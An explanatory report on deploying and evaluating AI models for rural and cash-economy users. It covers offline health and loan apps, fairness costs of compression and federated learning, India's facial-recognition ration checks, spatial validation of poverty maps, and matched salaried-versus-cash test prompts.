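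Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural Uganda* describes a five-day field trial of an offline app by Crane AI Labs. The 268 health workers who agreed to take part recorded at least 87 assessments offline, or about one for every three workers. During one long delivery, the app flagged a risk of eclampsia, and the midwife checked and ruled it out. The trial shows that the app can run in rural clinics, but it was too small and short to show whether the advice is accurate.

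Before the Google system arrived, Thai nurses emailed normal-looking eye photographs to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and usually had an answer one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message instead and got a reply within days, sometimes hours. An operator can likewise send urgent cases first when a connection returns, so that a query about a woman in labour goes ahead of a trader's request for next month's stock.

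A fallback rule should rely on facts already stored on the phone. The lender in the earlier example might renew small loans offline for anyone who repaid the last one. If that rule accepts 70% of good borrowers, then without any change to the model, the lender loses 18% of those in the village instead of 46% (30% of the 40% who can't connect, plus a tenth of the other 60%).

People can take over from a model only if they have the skill and the authority. Most of the Thai nurses could recognise an abnormal eye but could not judge how severe the disease was. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one told Beede and colleagues.

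### Accuracy lost in compression

Engineers usually compress a large model to fit it on a phone. Quantization stores each of the model's numbers with fewer digits, and pruning removes some of the numbers. Compression may change many individual answers while barely changing average accuracy. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding that quantization flipped between 5% and 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, even when accuracy fell by less than 2%. For example, if 60 out of 1,000 answers became wrong and 45 became right, 105 answers would have changed, but accuracy would have fallen by only 1.5 percentage points.

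Compressing a model sometimes does the most harm to people it already served badly. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) measured the time users need to correct a speech recogniser's mistakes. In the most extreme case, pruning half of a large model's weights widened the gap in correction time between Black and Asian speakers by 111%. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites similar evidence for phones that listen for a keyword, where heavy pruning sharply widened the gap between women and men.

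But compression doesn't always widen the gap between groups. In four of the Whisper tests the gap narrowed, because the best-served accent lost more accuracy. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization affected different groups about equally. Two direct comparisons cited in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) found pruning riskier than quantization, so it is more sensible to try quantization first.

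These studies compare accents, sexes and ethnic groups, but not rural and urban users or cash traders and card users. A compressed model would probably lose more accuracy on inputs that were rare in its training data, which are often rural. Finding out requires testing the compressed model separately on each group, on the phones that group uses.

### Training on users' phones

Federated learning trains a model without collecting users' data. Each phone trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changes, which a server combines into a new version. These systems commonly include a phone only while it is charging and connected to Wi-Fi.

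*Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) applied that rule to the activity records of 1,000 phones. Over 60% were available less than half the time, and 213 were available less than 5% of the time. If the server chooses at random among available phones, one available half the time will get ten times as many turns as one available 5% of the time. The model will then fit the habits of people with reliable power and home Wi-Fi. Phones on slow connections may also miss the deadline for sending their changes (*Fairness in Federated Learning*, 2025).

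Behfar and Mortier correct for uneven availability by weighting each available phone by 1 ÷ availability when choosing among them. A phone available 50% of the time gets a weight of 2, and one available 5% of the time gets a weight of 20. This cancels the tenfold difference in availability, so over a long enough period both phones are chosen equally often. In a test on a standard set of photographs divided among simulated phones, representation became more even with little loss of accuracy.

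Many people use only mobile data, and if their phones never qualify for a round, no weight can make up for their absence. Weights also can't raise a phone's participation above its availability, so a phone that is available 5% of the time can't take part in 10% of the rounds. An operator should count the users who never take part and get data from them another way, such as through a paid survey.

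### Face checks for food rations in India

The largest recent field case is in India, where pregnant women, new mothers and young children have needed a face match since July 2025 to collect food rations from village childcare centres. The government's app can match faces offline, and staff can record their daily work offline and send it within five days, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026).

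The offline mode doesn't cover the identity check that each person has to pass first, which uses a one-time password. Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, interviewed more than 15 childcare workers in three states. One, who earns 10,500 rupees a month, spends nearly 1,000 of it taking people to an office 12 kilometres away where the signal is strong enough. The phones in the government's pilot had 2–3 GB of memory, less than Ren's language model alone takes up.

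Many of the failures would have happened even with a perfect connection. One mother lost her rations because the app could not match her face to a photograph taken eight years earlier, and her password went to her husband's phone in Delhi. Auditors who blamed every failed check on poor signal would recommend more masts, which would not help her.

By June 2026, the app had matched 97.87% of the people eligible for rations. It had not matched the other 932,322, and the ministry did not tell parliament how many of them got their food. The match rate was 99.94% in Karnataka and 75% in Arunachal Pradesh, but the figures don't show how many failures were due to bad signal, old photographs or missing passwords.

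The match rate can also rise because workers remove people from the register. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors press them to show 100% on the government's dashboard, and often tell them to remove women who keep failing to match, at least three or four per centre, and add others who will pass. If 46 of a centre's 50 women match, its rate is 92%. Replacing the other four with women who match raises the rate to 100%, but the four who were removed lose their rations. To detect this, the government would need to record every failed attempt and its cause, every removal from the register, and whether each person received food.

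## Testing a model on the places where it will be used

A full log shows how a model performed after launch. The closest substitute before launch is to test it on people or places whose outcomes are already known from a census, a household survey or loans that have come due. The tester keeps some of these outcomes out of training, then checks how well the model estimates them.

Most testers shuffle all their records, train on perhaps 80% of them and test on the rest. That estimates how the model would do on more records from the same places, which is little help if the model is about to move from a capital city to farming districts. A test for that move should hold out whole districts or countries and give urban and rural results separately. It should also measure the decision the model is for, such as choosing the poorest 20% of villages. (Holding out later years is a different test, of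 whether a model stays accurate over time.)

### Why random splits flatter a model

Neighbouring villages usually share roads, soil, employers and prices, so they tend to be about equally rich. A random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test set. The model can then score well just by recognising the area, which doesn't help in areas missing from its training data.

With satellite images, the training and test sets can even show the same ground. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, includes one on poverty called PovertyMap. Each of its images covers a square about 6.7 km across, so if one village lies 3 km due east of another, their images share 55% of their area. Koh and colleagues split villages at random within the training countries and acknowledge that a model can score better on that split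 by memorising places.

Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, measured the effect in Sri Lanka. They estimated poverty in 13,985 local divisions, the country's smallest administrative units, from satellite data and the call records of two phone companies. The true values came from an index of household assets in the 2012 census. With a random split, the model found 87.0% of the poorest quarter of divisions. When the researchers kept all the divisions in each of 331 larger areas on the same side of the split, the figure fell to 82.9%. The full effect is probably bigger than four points, because areas on opposite sides of the split can still border each other and share phone masts.

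Other subjects show larger gaps. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) tested models that estimate what share of households in a census tract fail to return a form. The typical error of one model was 3.9 percentage points with random splits and 5.0 when whole regions were held out. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a global map of leaf traits whose R-squared fell from 0.62 to 0.30. (R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for.)

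Holding out places doesn't help if an earlier step has already used their outcomes. Algama and colleagues used a neural network to condense each satellite image into 128 numbers before they trained the main model. They can't establish whether that network had learned from the outcomes of the held-out areas, so even their 82.9% may be slightly too high. The safe order is to split the data first, then use only the training side for every step that learns from outcomes. A lender should likewise keep all of a borrower's loans on the same side of the split, and preferably all loans from the same market.

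### Matching the test to the planned use

Holding out whole regions can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose surveyors visited a random tenth of the villages in every district, and the government wants estimates for the other nine-tenths. Nearly every village on the new map will have a surveyed neighbour, so a model that recognises areas will be useful. Holding out whole districts would test it on a harder task than it will face. Wadoux and colleagues made this objection in their 2021 paper *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*.

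Linnenbrink and colleagues reran and extended that paper's simulation, which maps forest biomass in the Amazon. Random splits estimated the map's error well when the training points were scattered at random, but underestimated it when the points were clustered. Holding out blocks of land overestimated the error when the points were scattered at random. In most real surveys, the points are somewhere between randomly scattered and clustered.

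They favour matching distances. The tester measures how far each place to be scored is from the nearest surveyed place, then divides the surveyed places so that the test places are about as far from the training places. If half the villages to be scored are more than 40 km from any surveyed village, half the test villages should be more than 40 km from any training village. In the simulation, this gave reliable estimates except when the model was applied to an entirely new region. In that case, every way of splitting the data overstated the model's performance, because the new region differed from anything in the training data. A score from held-out countries is therefore likely to be too high for a country that is unlike all of them.

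| Planned use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Villages scattered among surveyed ones | Random villages, or groups matched on distance |
| Districts that the survey skipped | Whole districts |
| A country with no usable survey | Whole countries |
| A lender's first branches in a new region | All borrowers in whole regions |

*A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) reports accuracy under five set-ups, which differ in whether the training data came from inside or outside the target country and year. This is good practice for a map that other people will use, since its makers can't know which set-up will match each use.

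The tester should also publish the result for each held-out place, because the average can hide large differences between them. Algama and colleagues held out Sri Lanka's nine provinces one at a time and measured what share of the poorest quarter of each province's divisions the model found. It found 94% in Western Province, which contains the capital, 58% in Uva and 46% in Northern Province. Picking divisions at random would have found 25%. The national figure of 83% would be of little use to an aid agency planning to work in the north.

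### Separating a hard place from a shifted one

A model can score low in a new place without any distribution shift. Northern Province, for example, may be hard to predict even for a model trained there. Algama and colleagues suggest that conflict history, livelihoods and phone coverage may explain the differences between provinces, but they didn't test this. To find out how much of the error comes from shift, the tester has to keep the test places fixed and change only the training data.

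*Predictors without Borders* (Khan and Blumenstock, 2016), an early study of phone data, shows why it matters to test a model where it will be used. Khan and Blumenstock took ten days of call and text records from one phone company each in Ghana, Pakistan and Zambia. They computed about 3,000 measures of each subscriber's behaviour and tried to predict who would use mobile money in a later three-month period. In each country they sampled 10,000 people who never used it, 10,000 who used it at least once and 10,000 who used it every month. Each test compared the non-users with one of the other two groups, so guessing would be right half the time.

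Khan and Blumenstock asked whether the behaviour that predicts adoption in one country also predicts it in another, and their short answer was no. Models tested in the country where they were trained were right 71% to 78% of the time in Ghana and Zambia, but only 58% to 59% in Pakistan. The Ghanaian model did poorly in both of the other countries.

The results from Zambia are much better evidence for that answer than those from Pakistan. The Zambian model did well in Zambia, so the task was feasible there and the Ghanaian model's failure must be largely due to shift. In Pakistan even the local model barely beat guessing, so shift could not have lowered accuracy much. One likely reason for the local model's poor performance is that Pakistani shopkeepers who sell phone credit often make the mobile money transaction for the customer, which puts people who have never used the service on record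 as users. Those wrong labels reduce the measured accuracy of any model tested in Pakistan, wherever it was trained.

The inputs also differed a great deal. Subscribers sent or received an average of 39 texts a day in Pakistan, 11 in Zambia and 3 in Ghana, so a number that was unusually high in Ghana would have been ordinary in Pakistan. In Ghana, the most useful measures described a subscriber's network of contacts, while in Zambia they described how varied the subscriber's contacts and movements were.

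Three countries are too few to show how often models fail to transfer. PovertyMap covers 23 African countries, with satellite images and an index of household assets for 19,669 surveyed villages and urban neighbourhoods. Koh and colleagues trained a model on 13 or 14 countries, tuned it on four or five others and tested it on another four or five, then repeated this with five different groupings. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and true wealth, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

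As a control to isolate the effect of shift, they also trained a second model on the same number of images, drawn from all the countries, and tested it on villages in the same test countries.

| Training data | Overall | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries only | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| All countries, including the test ones | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The overall correlation differs by only 0.05, but the rural correlation differs by 0.14. Shift therefore mostly affected rural areas, which is hard to see from the overall figure. Shift doesn't explain all of the rural error, however, since the control's rural correlation was only 0.60 even with local training data.

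The control may exaggerate the effect of shift somewhat. Because it drew training images from the test countries at random, some test villages probably had close neighbours in the training data. The 0.14 therefore combines the benefit of training on the same country with the benefit of training on nearby villages. A government that surveys villages far apart can expect to gain less.

PovertyMap scores have risen since 2020. Koh and colleagues' standard model scored 0.45 on their official measure, the lower of the urban and rural correlations. Three training methods designed to cope with shift did no better (0.39 to 0.44). *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reported that the best published score was 0.53 and improved on it by giving the model information about location. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026), which adapts a model to each new place from a few examples,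 reached 0.58 in the weaker group and 0.86 overall. It used only one of the five groupings and ordinary colour images, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The drop in performance when a model is used in a new country has been harder to reduce. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 for new villages in the training countries and 0.83 across ten held-out countries. The model is better than the one from 2020, but the gap of 0.04 is the same as Koh and colleagues found in the same comparison (0.82 against 0.78).

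### What a high correlation can hide

A model can have a high overall correlation and still rank places poorly within urban areas, rural areas or both. Suppose, for example, that a country has equal numbers of urban and rural places. Mean wealth is +1 in urban places and −1 in rural ones, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. A model's only input is whether a place is urban, and it predicts +1 for every urban place and −1 for every rural one.

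The variance of wealth across the whole country has two parts:

- Between the groups: each group mean is 1 away from the national mean of 0, which contributes 1² = 1.
- Within the groups: the standard deviation is 1, which contributes another 1² = 1.

The total variance is 2. The model accounts for all of the first part and none of the second, so its R-squared is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 and its correlation with true wealth is √0.5 = 0.71. Those would be respectable results for a poverty map, but the model gives every village the same score, so it can't be used to tell which of two villages is poorer. It can't be used to rank urban neighbourhoods either.

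Real maps are better than this, but they depend on the same contrast. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) studied ten countries: Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country, they trained a simple model on satellite images of 75% of the regions, tested it on the other 25%, and repeated this 100 times. They scored the model by rank correlation, which compares only the order of places.

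Across whole countries, the rank correlation between predicted and true wealth was between 0.71 and 0.83. Within urban areas it was 0.51 to 0.74, and within rural areas 0.40 to 0.82. In every country, at least one of these two correlations was more than 0.09 below the national figure. Aiken and colleagues also used the images to predict only whether a region was urban. Outside India and the United States, the rank correlation between that prediction and true wealth was only 0.07 to 0.26 lower than the wealth model's. Much of the maps' accuracy therefore came from distinguishing urban areas from rural ones.

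Aiken and colleagues split regions at random because governments often use such maps to fill gaps in a country that surveyors have already covered. Their figures are probably too high for a country with no survey.

They hoped that phone data would help to tell places apart within urban and rural areas. The Sri Lankan study is encouraging but inconclusive. Of the 25 poorest among the country's 331 larger areas, the model identified 86% with phone and satellite data together, 69% with satellite data alone and 67% with phone data alone. Algama and colleagues don't break these results down by urban and rural areas, so the phone data may mostly have helped the model tell urban areas from rural ones. The combined version also used extra image features from the neural network, so the improvement can't be attributed to phone data alone.

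### Measuring the decision

An aid agency doesn't need an accurate wealth figure for every village. It needs to know which villages to help, and the matching test is to let the model choose as many places as the budget allows and count how many belong on the list. Algama and colleagues define this as

Recall@k = (places in both the model's poorest k and the true poorest k) ÷ k

The list of places chosen is as long as the list of places that should qualify, so each poor place left out is replaced by a less poor one. A recall of 83% therefore means that 17% of the places that should qualify are left out (the exclusion error) and that 17% of the places chosen should not have been. If the programme uses a fixed poverty line instead of a fixed number of places, the two errors will usually differ, and the tester has to report both.

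The model that only separates urban from rural can be scored in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 places, half of them urban, with wealth following a bell curve in each group. Of the poorest 200, about 194 are rural. The model gives all 500 rural places the same score, so an agency that wants to help 200 places has to draw lots among them. It will reach about 78 of the poorest 200, a recall of 39%. Drawing lots among all 1,000 places would give 20%. If the agency then runs a programme for only the poorest fifth of rural places, the model's recall falls to 20%, which is no better than drawing lots.

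Aiken and colleagues used their ten maps to simulate national programmes and programmes confined to urban or rural areas. Recall was 54% to 71% for programmes aimed at the poorest 20% of regions in the whole country, 46% to 65% for urban programmes and 38% to 73% for rural ones. Urban-only and rural-only programmes are fairly common, so the national figure will often be the wrong one to quote.

The nationwide programmes also divided the aid wrongly between town and country. In eight of the ten countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less than they would have with true wealth data. Models tend to predict values too close to the average, which makes poor villages look richer than they are and puts some above the cut-off. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth is less closely tied to living in a town, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. Aiken and colleagues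 think the maps there missed poor people in built-up areas that looked prosperous from above.

Setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas corrected the division of aid when the agency already knew which areas were urban, but didn't help when the satellite model had to predict that too. Separate cut-offs also don't change how places rank within each group, so they can't improve a programme limited to rural areas.

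Better models still need this kind of test. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a satellite model on about 70,000 neighbourhoods and villages in 38 African countries, keeping the training and test areas apart. The model's R-squared of 0.75 is near the top of the published range. But when they set a poverty line at 20 on a wealth index from 0 to 100, the model classified 20% of the poor places as not poor and 13% of the other places as poor.

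Recall depends on how many places the programme will choose, so the tester should calculate it for that number. In Sri Lanka's Northern Province, recall was 46% for the poorest quarter of divisions but 97% for the poorest three-quarters. Much of that improvement comes from choosing more divisions, because choosing three-quarters of them at random would find 75% of the poorest three-quarters on average. Across the country, the model found 65% of the 500 poorest divisions but 55% of the 100 poorest.

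The test sample should also have the same mix of people as the deployment population. Khan and Blumenstock's samples contained equal numbers of users and non-users, but the vast majority of subscribers didn't use mobile money. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 subscribers would use it, and the model classifies 75% of each group correctly. It will flag 375 future users and 2,375 people who will never use the service, so only 14% of those flagged will become users. That may still suit a phone company, since a text message costs almost nothing, but an agency handing out cash on the same basis would waste most of its budget.

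Finally, the test has to measure the outcome the programme is meant to address. Algama and colleagues compared their asset index with an official estimate of consumption poverty. Only 17 of the 25 areas poorest by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by assets, so choosing 25 areas from even a perfect map of assets would miss the other eight.

### Why urban areas do worse in one study and rural areas in another

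Koh and colleagues found lower correlations in rural areas (0.46) than in urban ones (0.59). Algama and colleagues found the reverse, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in rural areas and 0.52 in urban ones. Aiken and colleagues found both patterns with a single method. Their maps ranked urban areas more accurately in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and rural areas more accurately in the other seven countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. African villages therefore aren't always harder to rank than cities.

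One reason is that correlation depends on how much wealth varies within a group, as well as on the size of the model's errors. Suppose each prediction equals true wealth plus a random error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 everywhere. If true wealth within a group has a standard deviation of s, the correlation is

r = s ÷ √(s² + 0.8²)

Now suppose a statistician measures wealth in the same country with two indexes. The first counts cars, fridges and computers, which vary a good deal between urban neighbourhoods but are found in few villages. The second counts solid roofs, latrines and electric light, which vary between villages but are found in nearly every urban neighbourhood.

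| Index | Group | Spread of true wealth (s) | Spread of errors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, fridges, computers | Urban | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Cars, fridges, computers | Rural | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Roofs, latrines, electric light | Urban | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Roofs, latrines, electric light | Rural | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

The errors are the same size in all four rows, but changing the index reverses which group the model appears to do worse on. A tester who reports only correlations could easily conclude that the model estimates wealth less accurately in villages, or in towns, when it is equally accurate in both.

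Something like this probably happened in Sri Lanka. Algama and colleagues trained their model to recognise divisions below a fixed point on the asset index. All 1,925 divisions below that point are rural, so the model had no urban examples of them to learn from. Its scores for urban divisions measure how closely each one resembles a very poor rural division, which is a questionable way to rank city neighbourhoods. Urban divisions may also have covered a narrow range of the index. Algama and colleagues offer both only as possible explanations, and they warn that the lack of urban divisions below the line doesn't mean there is no urban poverty.

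Some features of PovertyMap put rural areas at a disadvantage. One of its inputs is light at night, which is low or absent across much of the countryside and so can't distinguish one dark village from another. To protect privacy, the survey organisers also shifted the recorded locations by up to 2 km in urban areas and up to 10 km in rural ones. Each picture extends only about 3.4 km from its centre to its edge, so some villages probably lie outside the pictures meant to show them. The distribution of wealth is also more skewed in rural areas than in urban ones, according to *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026), which uses a modified version of the source data.

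Much of the rural disadvantage in PovertyMap also comes from testing the model in countries it wasn't trained on. The rural correlation was 0.13 below the urban one when the model had no training data from the test countries, and only 0.05 below it when it did. These are averages over five groupings that varied a good deal, so the exact share of the gap due to crossing borders is uncertain. The Sri Lankan urban and rural figures come from a test within one country, so they don't include this effect.

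A tester therefore can't assume that the gap has the same direction as in another country, or even as for another measure of wealth in the same country. Kenya's premium formula, for example, needs its own urban and rural results. Next to each correlation, the tester should report how much the outcome varies within the group and the typical error in the outcome's own units. If the typical errors are similar and only the variation differs, more training data from the group with the lower correlation may do little to close the gap. A measure of poverty that distinguishes between people within that group may be more useful.

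## Testing language and vision models on informal-economy tasks

Testers can check a poverty map's ranking of villages against a census, but they have no similar reference for most of what people ask a chatbot, such as questions about a loan, a sick goat or a school form. So they have to write the tasks and find people who can judge the answers.

Language and vision models need testing on informal-economy tasks even though they learned from text and pictures from all over the world. Broad training helps with covariate shift. A model whose training images include a few thousand clay stoves will probably recognise more clay stoves than one trained on catalogue photographs of ovens. But some countries supply far more of the data than others. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took captioned images of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, from three public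 training sets and used a language model to work out each image's country from places named in the caption. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the images, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share was closely correlated with its GDP (0.82).

Adding languages changes the geographic mix of the data. South America accounted for 26.4% of the Spanish captions in one of the sets. But neither language nor country shows how people earn and pay. A photograph from Nairobi may show a bank lobby or a market stall, and a model can write excellent Swahili but give answers that only suit people with payslips. Basu and colleagues could count the images because the training sets are public. Companies seldom publish the training data for their commercial models, so an operator usually can't repeat the count for the model it plans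 to use.

### Household photographs by income

Much of the evidence on income comes from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world, with each family's monthly income. DeVries, Misra and colleagues used it in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) to test six object-recognition systems, five of them commercial services. The photographs came from 264 homes in 54 countries. A system was correct on a photograph if a human annotator agreed that any of its top five guesses matched the label.

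The systems' accuracy was about 10% lower in homes with a monthly income below $50 than in homes with more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. DeVries and colleagues suggest two main causes. The same kind of item can look different from place to place, and the systems labelled a bar of soap in Nepal as cheese, bread or other food. Items also appear in different surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. Both are covariate shift, since the correct label stays the same but the training images contained few similar examples.

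Newer models still do much worse on poorer homes. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced an image model from Meta, reports its accuracy and that of two older models:

| Model | Low-income homes | Medium-income | High-income | Gap, high minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 26.9 points |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 23.1 points |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 21.3 points |

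The gap in error rates between low-income and high-income homes shrank by about a fifth from SEERv2 to DINOv3, but it grew in relative terms. SEERv2's error rate was 3.0 times as high in low-income homes as in high-income ones (40.3% against 13.4%), and DINOv3's was 3.3 times as high (30.4% against 9.1%).

Training on more languages has done little to narrow the accuracy gap between income levels. *SigLIP 2* (2025) compares a Google image-and-text model trained partly on multilingual data with its predecessor. For models of the same size and image resolution, the largest such gap on Dollar Street narrowed by only 0.2 to 1.6 points and remained around 30 points. One version of the new model was much better at identifying the region a photograph came from (44.4% against 36.2%), but not much better at recognising poorer families' belongings.

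*STAMP* (2026) found that better vision models gained more accuracy on images from higher-income homes than on those from lower-income ones, the opposite of the pattern in Meta's figures. Its 1,600 images came from households with monthly incomes of $210 to $1,841, which leaves out the poorest homes in the 2019 study.

These gaps cannot be compared directly with the 2019 gap, because the studies used different images, income groups and scoring rules. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for another model to use. Many chat models contain such an encoder, but the newest chat models may do better or worse on photos from poor homes than these figures suggest. The safest conclusion is that the gap was still large in 2025.

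Some of the gap comes from how the test images are labelled. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Culture Affordance Atlas* that, on average, about 38% of the photographs under a Dollar Street label showed some other object. The label "bed" covers straw mats, and "toothpaste" covers the charcoal that a family in Malawi uses to clean their teeth. A model that correctly answers "charcoal" is marked wrong. The 38% is approximate because a language model made the comparisons.

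Nwatu and colleagues then searched the collection by function, using descriptions such as "object that provides a place to sleep" instead of "bed". The gap in recall between richer and poorer homes narrowed by a median of 6 points for CLIP, an older image-and-text model, and by 11 for SigLIP 2. But overall recall fell because the descriptions were easy to misread. For example, describing toilet paper as a means to clean oneself returned cleaning equipment. Giving both the name and the function worked better, with marked gains for poorer homes and slight losses for richer ones. Testers should have local people check the labels before counting errors.

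### Adding text to satellite images

Vision models have also struggled with satellite images of informal settlements. In *Population Mapping in Informal Settlements with High-Resolution Satellite Imagery and Equitable Ground-Truth*, Klemmer, Yeboah and colleagues (2020) trained small models on two settlements in Ibadan, Nigeria, to distinguish residential from non-residential patches of land. In a settlement in Lagos, the models were right 63% of the time. Always answering "non-residential" would have been slightly more accurate, since about two-thirds of the patches were non-residential. Starting from a model already trained on a standard set of photographs lowered accuracy.

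Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* that dense building and bright lights, the usual signs of prosperity, are poor guides to wealth in such places. Text might supply some of what the images miss. Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud (2026), in *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping*, tested this on about 60,000 neighbourhoods and villages across Africa, surveyed between 1990 and 2020. They gave a language model each place's name, coordinates and survey year, and asked it to estimate wealth and justify the estimate. They converted the text and a satellite image into lists of numbers, then fitted a simple regression to predict an index of household assets from 0 to 100.

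The table shows R-squared on places outside the training data:

| Inputs | Random places | Unseen countries | Unseen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Language-model text | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Text alone did about as well as images alone, and combining them did better than either. The benefit was smaller in unseen countries, where adding text cut the typical error only from 13.2 points to 12.1. It is also less certain there, because the combined R-squared ranged from about 0.34 to 0.72 depending on which countries Murugaboopathy and colleagues held out.

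Leaving a country such as Chad out of the regression's training data also doesn't remove it from the language model's training text, which may include reports on the same surveys. Murugaboopathy and colleagues think direct leakage is unlikely because the survey data are not openly available and accuracy showed no trend over the years, but they can't rule it out. A language model's estimates may also be worse for places that few people have written about.

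They also built an agent that searched the web for text about each place. The text it found did worse on its own than the satellite images, and adding it to the other two inputs made almost no difference (0.772 against 0.765 on random places).

*CityLens* (2025) tested how well vision-language models predict economic output in 13 cities. R-squared was 0.40 in the Global North and 0.17 in the Global South. These results are weak evidence about informal economies because the Global South group includes Moscow, Beijing and Shanghai.

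### Advice to farmers

Advice is harder to score than a photograph because an answer can be true but useless. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) criticizes language models for telling farmers to "apply fertilizer appropriately" when farmers need an amount and a date, such as 120 kg of urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting. A grader who checks only for false statements would pass the vague answer. The same paper notes that many developing regions have fewer than one farm adviser for every 1,000 farmers, so the realistic alternative to a mediocre chatbot may be no advice.

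*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a project in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that built a test from farmers' queries. The agricultural organisation Digital Green worked with agronomists to turn more than 2.2 million queries into 114 checked questions and answers. Agronomists also rated the models' replies. This is a good way to choose realistic tasks, but all 114 questions are in English. A high score would show that a model can answer tidy English questions about crops, but would be little evidence that it can help a farmer who mixes Swahili and English in a voice message.

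None of the results above isolates the effect of a cash economy. Dollar Street sorts homes by income, but a poor family may be paid digitally and a rich trader may deal in cash. A test in a local language may still assume that people have a salary and a bank account. An operator therefore has to measure the effect of cash directly.

### A matched test

The simplest way is to write each task twice, changing only the economic details. One version has a salary, a bank account and a street address. The other has seasonal cash income, a savings group and a landmark. Here are two sample pairs:

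| Task | Salaried version | Cash version |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | "I earn 30,000 shillings a month in a shop, paid into my bank account. I have three payslips and live at 14 Market Street. It is March. I want to borrow 20,000 shillings for a sewing machine and repay it by September. Where should I apply, what should I bring and when should I repay?" | "I earn 360,000 shillings a year in cash from beans, mostly after the harvests in July and January. I have a savings group passbook and live behind the mosque by the river. It is March. I want to borrow 20,000 shillings for a sewing machine and repay it by September. Where should I apply, what should I bring and when should I repay?" |
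| Fertiliser | "I will plant one acre of maize on 20 March. I have 9,000 shillings from my salary in the bank and live at 6 Mill Road. How much fertiliser do I need, when do I apply it, and how do I pay and get it delivered?" | "I will plant one acre of maize on 20 March. I have 9,000 shillings from the last harvest in my savings group's cash box and live past the mill, at the green gate. How much fertiliser do I need, when do I apply it, and how do I pay and get it delivered?" |

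The two borrowers have the same yearly income and want the same loan, but they need different advice. The shop assistant can repay monthly, while the farmer will probably need to repay most of the loan after the July harvest and might do best to borrow from the savings group. An answer that tells the farmer to bring payslips fails. In the fertiliser pair, the amount and application dates should match, because the field is the same. If the model recommends less fertiliser to the cash farmer, the economic details have changed a part of the answer they should not affect.

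The graders should be people who know the local options, such as a farm adviser or a loan officer who works with market traders, and they need written criteria. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a study of advice to rice growers in Japan, offers a useful model. Its crop scientists judged, among other things, whether the advice suited the farm, was feasible, took account of farmers' limited money and could be read during a work break. A test for cash users should also check whether the advice requires documents or services that the person doesn't have.

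The cash version may simply be harder. To check, the tester can ask local experts to answer both versions and mix their answers with the model's without telling the graders which are which. If the experts' answers also score 5 points lower on the cash version, the tester should judge the model's gap against those 5 points. Different graders should mark the two answers in each pair, so nobody marks one by comparing it with the other.

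Suppose the tester runs 100 pairs, and the graders accept both of the model's answers in 60, only the salaried one in 22, only the cash one in 6 and neither in 12. The model passes 82% of the salaried tasks and 66% of the cash tasks, a gap of 16 points. It fails the other 18% of salaried tasks even without the change in circumstances.

The evidence for a gap comes from the 28 pairs with one pass and one failure. If the economic details made no difference, these pairs should split about equally, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With only 25 pairs in total, similar rates might produce a split of 5 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time. Asking the same question ten times shows how consistent the model is, but it doesn't replace testing ten different tasks.

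The tester should also run every pair in each language that customers use, including mixtures. Suppose the pass rates are:

| Language | Salaried version | Cash version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 78% |
| Swahili | 80% | 55% |

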